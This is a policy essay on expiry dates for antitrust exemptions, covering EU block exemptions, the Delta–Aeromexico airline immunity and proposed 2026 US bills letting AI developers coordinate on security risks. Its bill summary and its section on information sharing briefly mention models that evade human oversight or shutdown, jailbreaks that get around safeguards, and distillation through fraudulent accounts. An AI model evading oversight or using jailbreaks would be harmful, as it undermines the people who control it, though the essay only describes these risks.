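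Britain kept a copy of the shipping exemption when it left the EU, but its competition regulator also declined to recommend a replacement, partly because an exemption under UK law alone would be much less useful once the European one had gone (CMA (2024)). Ships on these routes usually call in several countries, and their owners need legal protection in all of them. AI developers that sign an international safety agreement would face the same problem if their exemptions expired on different dates in different countries.

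### Technology licenses and joint research

The technology transfer exemption covers licenses that let one company use another's patents, software or know-how to make its own products. The 2014 version ran for twelve years, which Cooley's *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026) calls "an eternity in technology markets." The European Commission began its evaluation in 2022, published the findings in November 2024 and released a draft in September 2025. It adopted the new regulation on April 16, 2026, two weeks before the old one expired, according to its *Technology licensing agreements* (2026).

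The revision took four years and was modest. According to Cooley, it left the underlying logic unchanged. The new rules and guidelines add advice on data licensing and on technology pools, in which several owners license their patents as a package. They also cover, for the first time, groups of companies that negotiate together for the licenses they need. Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026) reports that the Commission left these groups out of the exemption but gave them detailed guidance.

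A small change after a long review may mean that the old rules were mostly sound. The review still achieved more than the three extensions of the American cybersecurity law, which changed only the expiry date. But the Commission's schedule is slow, and a company that started licensing data in 2018 had to wait eight years for rules that took data into account.

Companies whose existing licenses met the 2014 rules have until April 30, 2027, to comply with the new ones. This limited grandfathering would give a ten-year license signed in early 2020 a little over seven years of protection under the 2014 rules. For its remaining years, the license must either fit the new regulation or meet the four conditions of Article 101.

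The research and development exemption is closer to what AI developers might want, since it covers rivals that do research together, including technical testing, and then use the results jointly. The previous version was due to expire at the end of 2022, but the Commission wasn't ready and extended it by six months. Regulators use stopgaps too, although this one ended with a complete replacement, which took effect on July 1, 2023, and lasts until June 30, 2035. Agreements that satisfied the old rules had two years to adapt.

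Under the Commission's 2022 draft, companies researching an entirely new kind of product would have qualified for the exemption only if at least three comparable research efforts competed with theirs. During the consultation, companies objected that they could not know what their rivals were developing in secret. In response, the Commission dropped the condition but kept its power to withdraw the exemption from individual agreements that harm innovation.

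A twelve-year term can be too short for a long project. The exemption lets partners that do not compete with each other exploit their results jointly for seven years after the first sale. If two such companies start their research in 2029 and begin selling the product in 2034, the seven years run to 2041, but the regulation expires in 2035. For the last six years, they depend on a successor regulation that nobody has drafted. They have more reason to be confident than companies covered by an American stopgap, because the Commission has replaced this exemption at every expiry since 1985 and has usually given existing agreements time to adapt.

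Two of the exemption's limits would matter to leading AI developers. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent when they sign the agreement, and the few companies at the frontier might exceed that. An agreement also loses the whole exemption if it restricts the partners' output or sales, apart from some limits tied to joint production or distribution. Developers could probably run a shared testing program under these rules if their market share were low enough, but they might lose protection for the testing as well if they also promised to withhold models that failed.

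### Five years for Delta and Aeromexico

Many countries limit foreign ownership of their airlines, so carriers that cannot merge across borders form joint ventures instead. The US Department of Transportation can approve such a venture and exempt it from antitrust law to the extent necessary for it to proceed. In March 2015 Delta and Aeromexico applied to set fares and schedules together on flights between the United States and Mexico, and to share the revenue whichever airline carried the passenger. Without immunity, setting fares together would have been obvious price fixing.

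The department examined the whole US–Mexico market and its 1,687 city pairs. It concluded that the venture would add a viable competitor in 15 of those pairs and remove one only in pairs that together carried less than 1 percent of passengers. Its main concern was Mexico City's Benito Juárez airport, where the two airlines would control almost half of the *slots*, or permissions to take off or land at a given time. Mexico's method of allocating slots was opaque, and newcomers struggled to get any.

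In December 2016 the U.S. Department of Transportation approved the venture on condition that the airlines give up slots for 24 daily services at Mexico City and four at New York's Kennedy airport. It also limited the immunity to five years, according to its announcement, *DOT Grants Antitrust Immunity to Delta-Aeromexico* (2016). The department intended the limit to cover a period in which Mexico reformed its slot rules, according to its *Supplemental Order to Show Cause* (2025).

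Haynes Boone notes that the department's earlier grants to similar ventures had no such term, although it could revoke them at any time. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to end all airline alliances' immunity after three years unless the department renewed it, but the provision never became law.

Before the department made its decision final, Delta Air Lines and Aeromexico argued in *Objections of the Joint Applicants* (2016) that if they might have to separate in five years, they would design the venture to be easy to take apart. They would integrate less and have less time to recover what they spent, so they would have less reason to change routes or invest in joint operations. As a result, they said, passengers would lose some of the benefits that justified the immunity. The airlines also called the limit unnecessary because the department could already revoke the immunity.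 They warned that they would reconsider the venture if the department imposed its conditions.

They accepted the conditions anyway, and Delta greatly increased its stake in Aeromexico in early 2017. So the time limit did not prevent the venture or a large related investment. But Delta had announced in 2015 that it planned to buy more shares, and shares keep most of their value if immunity ends. Nobody can observe how much more the airlines would have integrated with a longer term.

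### How the expiry date lost its force

The immunity was due to end in December 2021, five years after the approval, although the department's 2025 proposal gives the original expiry as 2020. In December 2020, partly because of the pandemic, the department postponed the expiry until it had reviewed a new application. The airlines applied in March 2022. Two weeks later the department suspended the timetable for the review and never resumed it.

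A five-year exemption had become open-ended. A statute with a sunset clause expires if nobody acts, but a federal license usually continues if the agency hasn't decided whether to renew it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a license for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The act defines licenses broadly enough to include some exemptions. The rule protects companies from an agency's delays, but it also allows the agency to avoid a difficult decision for years.

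Mexico's conduct eventually led the department to act. A 2015 agreement committed both countries to *open skies*, which lets airlines choose their own routes, prices and number of flights. According to the department, Mexico began to break this agreement in 2022. It cut capacity at Benito Juárez, took slots away from US airlines and, in 2023, ordered cargo-only airlines to leave the airport. The department proposed ending the alliance's immunity in January 2024 and again, with fuller reasoning, in July 2025. On September 15, 2025, it issued a final order that would have ended both the approval and the immunity on January 1, 2026.

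### The argument over results and investments

The airlines attached the final order to their petition in the Eleventh Circuit case *Delta Air Lines, et al v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2025). According to the order, the partners by then held about 60 percent of the slots at Benito Juárez and could use their immunity to move flights and slots between themselves in ways that rivals could not. They also gained from the ban on cargo airlines, because they could still carry freight in the holds of passenger planes.

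The department also compared the venture's results with its promises. It had expected the partners to use Mexico City as a hub for connecting passengers. Instead, the share of passengers on Aeromexico's flights from the United States who ended their journey in Mexico City rose from 44 to 76 percent, and on Delta's from 28 to 51 percent. The partners' capacity between the two countries had also grown more slowly than their competitors'. The airlines replied that the department had chosen a misleading base year and that fast-growing budget airlines distorted the comparison. Although disputed, the comparison provided evidence of what the public received in return for the exemption, which most congressional renewals lacked.

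The airlines warned that ending the venture could cost consumers up to $800 million a year and endanger 21 routes and nearly 4,000 American jobs. They said they had launched flights in 37 new markets between October 2023 and June 2025, expecting the cooperation to continue. The department checked airline schedules and found that only 12 of these were entirely new. It also criticized the airlines' economist for assuming that Delta would park the affected planes, when it could fly them elsewhere.

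The expansion is hard to reconcile with the airlines' warning of 2016. Most of it came after January 2024, when they knew the department wanted to end their immunity. If doubt about it strongly discouraged investment, they should have held back. They may have expected to keep their immunity. A new route is also a fairly safe commitment, because an airline can move the plane if its plans change.

The department acknowledged that winding down the venture would be costly and disruptive. It had first proposed October 25, 2025, as the end date, and the airlines asked for at least March 28, 2026. The compromise date of January 1 gave them three and a half months, compared with the year or two that the Commission gave companies when it only revised its rules.

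### What the court decided

The airlines asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to overturn the order. The court suspended it on November 12, 2025, seven weeks before it would have taken effect. The court struck the order down on August 20, 2026, so the venture never lost its immunity.

The judges considered only whether the department had acted reasonably and explained itself, not whether the venture deserved to keep its antitrust exemption. Judge Elizabeth Branch (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, wrote for the majority that the department had failed to do so. It had always weighed a venture's effects across the whole market between two countries and the pairs of cities within it, but this time it relied on conditions at one airport with 21 percent of US–Mexico flights. Its full analysis was nine years old, and it had not explained why the results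 still held. The department had also treated open skies as a requirement for Delta and Aeromexico after approving two ventures at Tokyo's Haneda airport, which the US–Japan open skies agreement did not fully cover.

Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed with the majority only about Haneda. Rosenbaum thought a regulator that has already studied a venture and kept watching it may concentrate on the problems it first identified. This seems the more practical approach to a time-limited exemption. The department had set a five-year term because of the slot problem in Mexico City, so that problem was the natural subject of the review. The majority answered that an exemption can do harm at one airport and more good elsewhere, which a narrow review would miss.

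In *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) points out that American merger law does not allow this kind of balancing. A merger that harms competition in one market is unlawful even if it brings benefits in others, and a joint venture can work much like a merger. Under the majority's approach, a regulator may have to tolerate harm to some customers because others gain.

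DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture's approval* (2026) confirms that the approval and antitrust immunity remained in effect after the ruling. The Department of Transportation could seek a rehearing or Supreme Court review, or issue a better-supported order. Airways reports that the department told Reuters it would keep working with Mexico and that recent talks had been encouraging.

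### What changes when a regulator decides

The clearest advantage of leaving renewal to a regulator is that the regulator must give reasons outsiders can test. The Commission published its evidence on shipping before the exemption ended, and the American court could check the Department of Transportation's reasoning against the department's earlier decisions. No court could have reviewed the expiry of the college financial aid exemption in the same way.

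Court review also made it harder to end the airlines' exemption. If the department had ruled on the 2022 application, the airlines would have had to show that the venture still deserved approval. The department would have needed good reasons to refuse, but the airlines would have had to supply most of the evidence. Instead, the department left the application undecided and revoked the existing immunity, so it had to show that the venture had become harmful. The Commission avoids this difficulty because its exemptions end on their expiry dates unless it adopts a new regulation.

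A regulator's decision can still be political. In 2016 the airlines accused the department of using their application as leverage to change Mexico's slot rules. In its 2025 order, the department denied that this was its objective, but added that it would be "neither wrong nor undesirable" if the decision induced Mexico to comply. In August 2025, between the second proposal and the final order, Mexico promised to return the confiscated slots and changed its airport law. The timing suggests that pressure worked, although the department was also using other measures against Mexico. The secretary of transportation signed the final order personally, which PaxEx.Aero describes as somewhat rare.

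Mexico's slot policy at least affected competition among airlines, unlike the dispute over social media that blocked a long renewal of the cybersecurity law. But Delta and Aeromexico stood to lose their venture because Mexico did not comply, and they could not make it comply. An agency with power over an AI safety agreement could put similar pressure on developers, for example by delaying renewal until they conceded a dispute over government contracts.

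The risk of capture depends partly on the agency's other duties. The Department of Transportation has a legal duty to strengthen American airlines' position against foreign ones, which could make it too generous to a venture with an American partner or lead it to favor that venture's American rivals. American Airlines, one of the two largest competitors on US–Mexico routes, supported ending the immunity and stood to gain from it. The Justice Department also supported the decision, but it could only comment, whereas a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act needs the attorney general's approval.

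The Commission's eventual refusal to renew the shipping exemption counts against the idea that the industry had captured it, although it had renewed the exemption five times and the lines kept their protection for 29 years while customers complained. Shipping customers were unusually well placed to oppose renewal, because many are large companies with trade associations that can collect data on prices and service and answer a consultation in detail. Students who lost financial aid had no such organization, and people who might be harmed by a weak AI safety agreement probably would not have one either.

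## The AI security collaboration bills of 2026

In 2026 members of both parties proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies that has no expiry date. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let developers warn one another about dangerous uses of their models and, if they first notified the Justice Department, agree to delay or limit a model. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version, H.R. 9914, the same day. The sponsors closely followed the 2015 cybersecurity law but left out its sunset clause.

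### What the bill would protect

The exemption applies only to work on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk." The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or uses a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- A model substantially helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
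- A model disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- A model substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
- A model improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- A model is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend one another staff, software or data. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. A company that received information could use it only for security and would need reasonable internal controls against other uses.

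Before beginning a joint delay, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval or a reply, so they could hold back a model the same day. The Defense Production Act process is much slower, but it requires the attorney general to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work. The AI bill does not require any official to make that finding.

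If sued, the companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of their conduct to serve other purposes. If four developers agreed to hold back their next models for 90 days, and one of them was already running three months late, that developer would gain commercially from the agreement, and a customer could argue that safety was not its exclusive purpose.

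The bill states that its protection for exchanging information does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices and costs. It lists no such limits for agreements to delay. If one developer agreed to hold back its biology models and another its hacking tools, a customer might call this market division. The companies' defense would then depend on proving their purpose.

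The attorney general could also ask a court to stop joint conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. An administration that opposed a slowdown might argue that holding back American models would help China develop dangerous ones first. If the companies had proved their purpose, an injunction on that ground would end the delay without making them pay damages for it.

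### How the exemption grew stronger in five weeks

The proposal began as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Latta offered one version in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Schiff and Banks submitted a similar one in July, which appears in the Congressional Record on govinfo.

| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff–Banks amendment, July 13 | Senate bill, July 23 |
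|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects when companies delay a model | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate the delay | The same | Coordinating, or making the agreement itself |
| Who receives notice | Attorney general and FTC | Attorney general | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| What defeats the protection, apart from a failure of proof | A finding by either agency of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The same finding by the attorney general | For injunctions only, proof that the conduct is likely to raise overall risk |
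| Expiry date | None | None | None |

Neither the June nor the July amendment would have exempted companies that the attorney general determined were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition, and neither required a court to agree. A new attorney general with a different view of AI could have made that determination, and private plaintiffs could then have argued that the companies had no protection. The exemption would therefore have been only somewhat more dependable than a letter from the Justice Department.

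The bill of July 23 leaves the decision to judges and expressly protects the agreement to delay as well as the discussions around it. Both changes make the exemption more valuable to companies. Other changes narrow it slightly. For example, the bill requires a "substantial" risk from self-improving AI, while the amendments required only a "reasonable" one. The sponsors removed the mechanism for ending the exemption but did not add an expiry date.

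*Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, and the one-page summary *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, present the Senate and House bills as a single measure. Both describe the safeguards against abuse, but neither mentions an expiry date.

### A permanent exemption that companies could still lose

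The bill would not require Congress to review the exemption, or require developers to give an end date when they notify the Justice Department of a delay. Several developers could, for example, give notice in 2027 that they will withhold models with certain biological skills until they have a reliable safeguard. If the safeguard is ready in 2029 but they keep withholding the models, no deadline would force them to explain why.

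The purpose test would still limit the developers. Once the safeguard worked, they would find it hard to prove that they were holding back models only for safety, so their protection would weaken as their reason for cooperating disappeared. The limit is sensible, but it works only if somebody sues. Customers might not know that the agreement exists, because the bill exempts the notices from public records requests and orders officials to withhold them.

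The bill would also keep Congress poorly informed. The Justice Department could use a notice "solely for the purpose of" seeking an injunction. Read strictly, those words would stop the department from revealing the notices' substance in a report to Congress, and the bill doesn't require such a report anyway. The 2015 cybersecurity law, despite its weaknesses, requires inspectors general to report every two years.

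A permanent exemption would not necessarily give companies security either. AI developers could lose their protection for past years because of their motives, much as the universities accused of breaking the need-blind condition could lose theirs. An email in which one executive welcomed a delay for commercial reasons could endanger the protection years later. For a long project, a six-year exemption with clear conditions might be safer than a permanent one that depended on the companies' purpose.

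### A definition borrowed from an expiring law

The bill does have one link to an expiry date, probably by accident. It takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" (its term for those who can use the exemption) from section 102 of the 2015 cybersecurity law. That law is due to expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. During a lapse, a plaintiff might argue that these terms no longer had a legal meaning and that the AI exemption therefore protected nothing.

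In Hassett v. Welch (1938), the Supreme Court held that a statute that refers to a specific provision of another law adopts that provision as it read when the statute was enacted. In Jam v. International Finance Corp. (2019), the Court compared this to cutting and pasting. Later amendments to the provision do not change what the statute adopted, and courts have generally treated a later repeal the same way.

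A reference to a general body of law works differently. Jam concerned a 1945 statute that gave international organizations the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. That statute did not name a particular provision, so the Court applied the current rules on foreign governments rather than those of 1945.

The AI bill borrows its definitions from a specific section of the cybersecurity law, so the cut-and-paste rule should apply. If Congress passed the bill in 2027 and the cybersecurity law lapsed in 2028, the definitions would almost certainly survive. The rule is only a presumption, and a plaintiff could argue that Congress knew the borrowed section was temporary. But it would be odd for legislators to end a permanent exemption by letting its definitions lapse when they could have written an expiry date into the bill.

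The plaintiff would have a better argument if the borrowed section had lapsed when Congress passed the AI bill. But the section's text would still be in the U.S. Code, and judges are reluctant to read a new statute in a way that gives it no effect.

If a court rejected the borrowed definition, the companies would probably still be exempt from federal antitrust law, because "antitrust laws" has a familiar federal meaning, set out in the Clayton Act. But the 2015 definition also includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law, and the AI bill adds a sentence explaining when they count as consistent. Without the definition, the exemption might no longer block state suits.

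The risk is therefore small, but a cautious lawyer would still have to consider it, and the bill is supposed to spare lawyers that work. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the definitions into the bill. Cross-references are also easy to get wrong. For example, the injunction clause in the Schiff–Banks amendment of July 13 refers to companies "described in section 3," but the amendment has no section 3.

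### Three years for overriding state AI laws

Another AI bill from the same summer does contain expiry dates. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still apply their general laws and regulate what happens after a model's release. The restriction on states would end three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it prior to that date."

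The draft puts the same three-year limit on its system of independent safety audits for large developers, so companies would lose their protection from state laws on the day the federal audits ended. This gives both sides a reason to negotiate a renewal, since most developers want the override of state laws and many safety advocates want the audits. When a temporary antitrust exemption expires, only the companies would lose something, unless Congress tied the exemption to a duty that expired with it.

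The draft does not explain its three-year limit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an opinion article in which the two sponsors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties." The sponsors were arguing for bipartisanship, and if anything, their aim of lasting policy fits poorly with a three-year limit.

Politics is the more likely explanation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the idea of a three-year override had already brought Trahan significant pushback. A permanent one would presumably have brought more. Governors, attorneys general and members of Congress can also defend states' powers, while customers who might wait longer for an AI model have no comparable defenders. The antitrust exemption's sponsors present it mainly as protection against Chinese theft,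 a goal few legislators want to oppose.

Obernolte and Trahan wrote a three-year limit into their own bill, but the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists both as cosponsors, and that bill's antitrust exemption has no such limit. A disagreement between two separate groups of legislators therefore cannot explain the difference. Neither bill's sponsors appear to have explained it in public.

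### The case for the exemption

The sponsors' main example is distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic found that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An operation of this size may spread its accounts across several American developers, each of which sees only the activity on its own service. The companies could identify the operators sooner by comparing account details, network addresses and patterns of questions.

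*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security by writers from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bills' sponsors, argues that fear of antitrust law prevents AI companies from collaborating on security. Its best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole said that members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. He also said that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

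This is more direct than most evidence about antitrust fears, because Meserole described conversations his own members had avoided. But those members would benefit from an exemption, and the law may be less of an obstacle than their lawyers think. Technical details about fraudulent accounts resemble the cyber threat information the federal agencies described as low risk in 2014. According to the article, some sharing is presumably legal already, and competition and personal rivalries may also discourage the companies from collaborating.

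The case is stronger for agreements to delay releases. Suppose the government asks developers for 30 days to examine each new model before release, and several of them think it needs 90. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. If they all promise to wait, none falls behind, but the promise restricts output and might be illegal per se. Congress could instead require every developer to wait 90 days, which would need no agreement among rivals.

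Supporters also argue that existing procedures are too slow. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion, but the answer often takes months, and a researcher who finds a flaw in a rival's model may need to call that rival the same day. According to the article, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers make such calls freely, and small companies have the fewest resources for legal review. An exemption would help, but lawyers would still be involved. Someone would have to confirm before the call that the flaw fits one of the six risks, and the company receiving the warning would need internal controls.

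The bill's endorsers include the software industry's trade association, a group that shares security information among hospitals, several AI safety organizations, and Google, the only leading AI developer on the list from Whitesides's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent." Senator Simon used the same reasoning with the television networks in the 1980s. It is a good reason for an exemption even if the companies' fears are exaggerated, but it supports a temporary exemption just as well as a permanent one, since three years were enough to take away the networks' excuse.

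### From the defense bill to the September dispute

The sponsors first tried to attach their proposal to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The Senate received the Schiff–Banks amendment on July 13 and ordered it "to lie on the table," a routine step that leaves an amendment available for a later vote. Banks had other proposals competing for space in the same bill. Two days later, a news report republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) said that three measures to limit China's access to AI chips were likely to go into a package of agreed amendments.

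Gold reported on September 17 that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense legislation, but negotiations continued and it did not become law that summer. By then, little time was left for a separate bill. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance for Congress to act on AI before the November midterm elections as "essentially shut."

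The argument became much more public in September, when leading AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360, meaning an attempt to keep newer competitors out. The FTC chair also expressed doubts. Latta's June amendment would have given the FTC notice of every joint delay and the power to seek injunctions, but the Senate bill gives the agency no role.

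The gap between the bill and the companies' broader-sounding request may be smaller than it looks. The bill allows companies to cooperate only for limited purposes, but it lets them restrict a wide range of activities, including the development and training of AI. Because the risks it covers include AI that improves itself in dangerous ways, developers who agreed to slow research on self-improving models could claim the exemption if they gave notice and could prove their purpose.

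The "moat-digging" charge is strongest where an agreement limits other companies' access. If the leading developers all agree to delay a model's release, a newcomer outside the agreement has a chance to catch up, but if they agree to offer powerful models only to trusted partners at first, a start-up without access may fall behind competitors that have it. The bill protects agreements that limit the "use" and "deployment" of AI, so it could cover this arrangement. The supporters' article in Just Security suggests that it could delay distillation, so the security measure may be hard to separate from a commercial advantage.

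Also in September, four consumers sued the leading developers, alleging that they had already made an illegal agreement to slow development. The bill would probably not help the companies, because it has no retroactive provision and protects a joint delay only if they notify the Justice Department beforehand. The developers' more obvious defense is that they made no agreement. Public statements in favor of a slowdown, even similar ones in the same month, are not enough to prove an agreement without evidence that the companies made commitments to one another.

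Supporters of an exemption can point out that no letter or guideline from a federal agency would have prevented the consumers' lawsuit. Opponents can answer that the public learned through private suits what the universities had done under their exemption. The consumers may not win, but if a judge lets the case proceed, they can demand the developers' internal records.

### Guidance, an exemption or an expiry date

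On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published responses from antitrust experts. It had asked them whether an agreement among AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. The Chamber, which represents business, chose the experts, did not name them, and did not report how many held each view, so the responses are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

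The experts disagreed about what current law allows. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Another doubted that judges or agencies may weigh safety against lost competition, and feared that allowing it would bring other social and economic goals into antitrust cases. One preferred regulating AI before release, arguing that the leading developers have already shown they lack the right incentives. A respondent who favored letters from the Justice Department wished to have more confidence in the agencies that would write them.

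Guidance would still leave companies open to suits by customers and states. That risk may be tolerable when companies share technical warnings, but it is a serious problem when they agree to hold back a model.

Neither the published responses nor the supporters' article in Just Security discusses an expiry date. Felstead's proposal to amend the law on joint research ventures, which would make protection for safety restrictions time-limited, comes closest to a direct argument for one. The Antitrust Modernization Commission's advice to put a sunset clause in every exemption would also apply.

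The closest thing to an argument against an expiry date comes from CNAS (2026), a Washington research group on national security. It wrote in March that repeated expiry and short extensions of the 2015 cybersecurity law were undermining the certainty that companies and the government need. But it also complained that the law had not kept up with AI, and saw the renewal as a chance to update it. These complaints conflict, because a permanent law would have provided certainty but left Congress with no deadline for updating it.

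One expert preferred guidance because a statute may become obsolete, and also feared that short-term politics would shape whatever Congress passed. An expiry date would reduce the risk that an outdated exemption stays in force for decades, but it would expose the exemption to those politics again at every renewal.

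## Writing an expiry clause for safety agreements that run for years

The AI security bill of 2026 would give the same permanent protection to a phone call about a stolen model and a promise to hold back models for years. If Congress added an expiry date, it would matter for the call only if someone sued over it, because the call ends within the hour. But the promise, or a laboratory that the companies had built together, might continue past the date.

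### How long each kind of agreement needs protection

A warning about a threat needs protection on the day a company sends it, and afterward for as long as someone can still sue. The Frontier Model Forum has the best-known arrangement for such warnings among AI developers, an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes sharing as voluntary, open only to members and limited to three subjects:

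- weaknesses in models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon

The published terms include no end date and no promise to delay a model. Experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections. By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. Members did this without an exemption written for AI, although the Forum's director told Congress that antitrust worries kept them from discussing some subjects. Much of this sharing would probably continue if a future exemption expired.

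A joint test of an unreleased model takes weeks or months, so it would fit within almost any exemption unless it began in the exemption's last few months. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models they had already released. Felstead suspects they left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

A shared testing body or research program needs protection for years, because its members pay for staff and equipment before they see much benefit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government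 oversight.

That last feature matters for antitrust. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court shielded the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law largely because the federal agency that oversees FINRA also supervised them. An unsupervised AI body could not make that argument, but it might not need to if it only wrote standards and ran tests. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under current law. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

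A lasting commitment to delay is the hardest kind of agreement to fit within an expiry date, even when each delay is short. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging." He later proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a forecasting model, where a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months. The total delay exceeds 60 days presumably because the rule applies to each new model. If the antitrust exemption expired after the second model, the companies might abandon the later waits.

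Developers would need an antitrust exemption for a delay only if they promised one another to wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants limits of this kind in legislation, and Felstead points out that companies obeying a legal requirement are not conspiring with each other. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds hopelessly short.

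According to Felstead, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have produced the most developed scheme for such a promise. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once the developer has dealt with the danger and the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The antitrust risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, larger if each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, and largest if they sign a formal agreement with one another. Nobody can say in advance how long a stop will last, because that depends on how hard the problem is to fix.

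### A program that outlasts its exemption

Suppose several developers are considering a shared testing program (all figures here are invented). The program would cost $40 million to set up and bring them benefits of $15 million a year for five years, a net gain of $35 million. The exemption that protects it lasts two years, and the developers think there is an even chance that Congress will renew it for the other three. If Congress does not, they will close the program.

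| Legal protection | Net gain if Congress renews | Net gain if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, with no risk to past conduct | 35 | −10 | 12.5 |
| Two years, after which past conduct could cost the companies 30 | 35 | −40 | −2.5 |
| The same, with a savings clause | 35 | −10 | 12.5 |
| The same, with grandfathering until the end of year five | 35 | 35 | 35 |

After two years the companies have received 30 in benefits and spent 40, so closing the program leaves them 10 short. If they could also lose 30 in lawsuits over those two years, the program has an expected loss at even odds of renewal, and they would need a 53 percent chance of renewal to break even. A savings clause lowers that to 22 percent by removing the lawsuits, but the companies still lose three years of benefits if Congress doesn't renew. Grandfathering preserves those benefits, so the companies no longer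 need to guess how Congress will vote. The program is worth the full 35 only if the law also protects them from suits filed after year five, because otherwise they could still be sued then for past conduct.

The example simplifies by treating a benefit in year five as equal to one in year one, and by assuming that the companies can't redesign the program to satisfy ordinary antitrust law. It also treats renewal as random. If Congress usually renewed useful exemptions and ended harmful ones, companies with a good program would have better odds of renewal, and the threat of expiry would mainly affect companies with harmful exemptions.

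The table also counts only the companies' gains. Suppose the program includes a promise to hold back some models, which costs customers 20 a year, or 40 over the first two years. A court that found the agreement illegal would triple that to 120, so a one-in-four chance of losing such a case would give the companies their expected loss of 30. A savings clause removes that risk for the companies, along with any chance that customers will recover their 40. Grandfathering then brings the companies another 45 over three years and costs customers another 60. The public might still benefit overall if the program prevented a serious accident, but that benefit would not appear in the companies' accounts.

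### The date and what survives it

None of the sample clauses below comes from a real bill. The simplest one sets the term:

> This exemption covers conduct from January 1, 2028, through June 30, 2033.

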